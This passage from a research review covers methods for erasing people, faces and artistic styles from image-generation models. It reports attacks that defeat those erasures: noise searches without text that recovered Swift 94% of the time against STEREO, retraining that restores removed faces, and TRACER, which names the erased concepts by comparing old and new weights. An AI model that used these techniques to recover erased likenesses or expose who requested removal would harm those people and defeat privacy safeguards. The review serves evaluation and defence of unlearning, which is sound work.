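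If z is the noisy version of a picture of Swift, x′ is the edited version without noise, and α and σ are the proportions of picture and noise, then the noise that VisualErase trains the model to predict is

(z − αx′)/σ

This is the noise that would produce z if added to the edited picture. Suppose one number in the picture is 0.8 for Swift and 0.2 for the invented face, with α = 0.6, σ = 0.8 and true noise of 0.5. Then z is 0.88 and the training target is 0.95. The model learns to treat the difference between the two faces as extra noise and remove it.

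The training does this both with the original prompt and with no prompt, while another loss term keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures unchanged. Training without a prompt mattered most. In an experiment on Van Gogh's style, a test that uses no text could still recover the style 66% of the time after training only with the prompt, compared with 2% after training only without it.

That test looks for a starting noise that makes the edited model draw the target without a prompt. For Swift, it succeeded 94% of the time against STEREO, which had scored 0% on six other tests that search for words or their numerical equivalents. STEREO had apparently cut the link between Swift's name and face without removing the likeness. VisualErase scored between 0% and 8% on all seven tests. Its pictures of ordinary scenes were about as good as the original model's, with an FID of 13.8 compared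 with 14.0. STEREO's was worse, at 18.3.

Some of the 8% may be face detector errors. Xiang and colleagues print all eight pictures that counted as recoveries in three of the tests, and say that none looks like Swift. The gaps in their testing are a larger concern. Swift was the only celebrity, and the model was again Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test without text came from the same research group. None of the seven tests involved retraining the model, which is how Liu and Zhang brought back objects that ESD had removed. Images of ordinary scenes don't show whether removing Swift also affected other singers' faces.

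### Removing several people in a row

A provider that honours removal requests will have to remove people one after another, and a later removal can undo an earlier one. In *ROVER*, Huang, Chen and colleagues studied this with the older kind of face generator that GUIDE edits. They removed up to five people in turn, and also tried to restore a removed face by training the generator on very similar faces.

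The retraining almost completely undid GUIDE's removal, raising the similarity between a removed face and the original to about 0.9. With ROVER, the similarity stayed between 0.04 and 0.10. In the run of ordinary removals, similarity rose gradually with both methods, averaging 0.23 with GUIDE and 0.15 with ROVER after the fifth request.

ROVER's result under retraining is less impressive than it sounds because the retraining doesn't change the real generator. When a request would replace a face with a very similar one, ROVER treats it as an attack, freezes the real generator and trains only a copy, so the real generator gives the same result afterwards. That could be useful to a company that lets customers request changes to a model on its servers, but it wouldn't stop somebody who had downloaded the weights from retraining them directly.

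A version without the decoy is a better test of the removal itself. It scored 0.21 for the original photograph after retraining and 0.34 for other photographs of the same person, which is much better than GUIDE. But the retraining apparently still included ROVER's own penalty on changes to the weights, which an attacker would leave out. The penalty is supposed to keep each removal at right angles to earlier ones, but the printed formula penalises the part of the change at right angles to the previous weights, so minimising it would mainly keep the changes small.

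So ROVER partly addresses the problem of repeated removals, and its protection against retraining depends on the provider controlling who trains the model. Huang and colleagues ran all these tests themselves, and none used a model that takes text prompts.

### Similar faces and related styles

*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage to similar people to features that identities share, such as a profession, an appearance or the kind of prompt that mentions them. A method that subtracts everything associated with Barack Obama may therefore also remove some of what the model learned about Joe Biden.

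Some methods steer a model away from a person by subtracting the same amount from every prompt. Shivam and colleagues measure how much of the target is present before subtracting anything. They use a sparse autoencoder to find a direction d that separates prompts about the target from other prompts. For each word, they calculate

a = max((z − μ) · d, 0)

where z is the word's list of features and μ is the average for prompts about other people. They then subtract a·d. Suppose the measurement is 3 for "Obama", 0.4 for "Biden" and −1 for "baker". A fixed subtraction of 3 would push all three words by the same amount, and Biden's would end up far on the other side of the average. The new method subtracts 3 from Obama, 0.4 from Biden and nothing from the baker.

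On 4,000 prompts covering 100 celebrities, this method gave the best balance of erasure and preservation among the seven that Shivam and colleagues compared. Biden still loses the 0.4 that the method treats as shared between the two politicians. The method runs while the model is generating, so its designers say that it isn't resistant to tampering and recommend it only for a provider that controls the software.

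*Unlearn in Context* (2026) finds that erasure methods trained on little more than a name tend to damage related concepts, and that training on about twenty varied sets of prompts for each target reduces the damage. The variety also improved erasure. For the video game character Mario, an automatic identity score fell from 12.70 to 8.60 with one method and from 11.03 to 6.00 with another. The paper also reports results for erasing ten celebrities at once.

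Removing a person's face from a generator can only be so precise. To make a face generator forget someone thoroughly, Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues train it on that person's photographs and on mixtures of them, so that it forgets a whole region of similar faces. That region could include a close lookalike. A smaller region would protect the lookalike, but the generator might then still reproduce the erased person from an unusual photograph.

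When a style is removed, the damage to other styles evidently depends as much on the removal method as on the pair of artists. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reports how removing Van Gogh affected the styles of four other artists. Concept ablation hardly removed Van Gogh, whose CLIP score fell only from 29.21 to 28.80, yet it changed pictures in Monet's style drastically, with an FID of 139, and those in the styles of Picasso, Warhol and Caravaggio less, with FIDs of 70 to 73. AdaVD removed more of Van Gogh but changed Monet the least, with an FID of 2.7 compared with 6.8 to 8.4 for the others. Even if Monet's style is the closest of the four to Van Gogh's, resemblance alone doesn't explain both results.

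It isn't clear what even a perfect method should do with related styles. Presumably everyone agrees that removing Obama's face should leave Biden's intact. Lu and colleagues ask whether removing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and have no answer. If the model keeps Munch's style, a user can ask for it and get some of what Van Gogh's name used to produce. If the model loses it, the developer has removed an artist's style because of habits that several painters shared. The same problem would arise with columnists who write short sentences and address their readers directly.

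### Finding the erased names in the weights

An edit can also reveal whom it was meant to protect. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who erases undisclosed concepts from a public model and publishes the result. Anyone can then subtract the old weights from the new ones.

The difference has the strongest effect on the inputs that the edit was meant to change. In the earlier UCE example, an edit that erased only Pellow moved no name further than hers. Someone with a long list of names could therefore search it for the ones that best account for the difference. TRACER, a program by Deng and colleagues, does this for many kinds of edit without generating pictures or needing information about which method the developer used. When several concepts are missing, it picks the best match, then repeatedly looks for the name that best accounts for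 the rest of the difference until no candidate stands out.

TRACER took seconds and identified the complete set of erased objects in nearly every edited version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It was right every time for models edited with UCE, even with twenty objects erased. For ESD, it was right every time with one or three objects erased and 94% of the time with five. A simpler approach, which compared pictures from the original and edited models for each candidate object, found only a third of the missing objects when ESD had erased three.

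Deng and colleagues cite people who ask for removal as an example of what is at stake, but their main tests used objects. People's names may be harder to tell apart, and the method requires the target to be on the list of candidates. If it works for people, it would be particularly bad for someone like Pellow. Nobody would have guessed from the original model that a regional columnist had asked to be removed, and an attacker could use the list of erased names to choose whom to try to recover.

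This problem arises only if both versions are public. A company that runs its edited model privately doesn't expose the weights, and methods such as CARE that act during generation don't change them. Filtering Pellow out before training leaves no earlier version to compare.

### What a lasting removal would have to withstand

Removal can't stop somebody from teaching the model Pellow's face and style again, but relearning them should take as much data and training as learning a stranger's. Retraining a large model without Pellow for comparison would be too expensive for most developers, so a tester could use a stand-in, such as a columnist with a similar career whose archive exists only on paper. If the model could imitate Pellow after training on 20 columns but needed 200 for the stand-in, it would still contain some information about her.

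To test whether her private life has been removed, a tester would use Deeb and Roger's kind of test, retraining the model on the facts about Hull, nursing and the newspaper and then asking about her brother. If the removal worked, the model should do no better than it does on questions about the stranger's family after similar training.

The tests would have to include some that the method's designers hadn't seen, because STEREO went from 0% to 94% when the search no longer used text. They should also cover changes the model will go through anyway, so the tester should look for Pellow again after the developer has removed a hundred more people and a customer has fine-tuned the model for an unrelated job.

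Someone other than the developer should choose which other people to check for damage, and should do so after the edit, starting with those who look, sound or write most like Pellow. If the developer has promised to keep the style, a request for four short sentences, one very long one and no semicolons should work as well as it did before. A stranger who compares the published weights with the old ones shouldn't be able to tell that Pellow asked to be removed.
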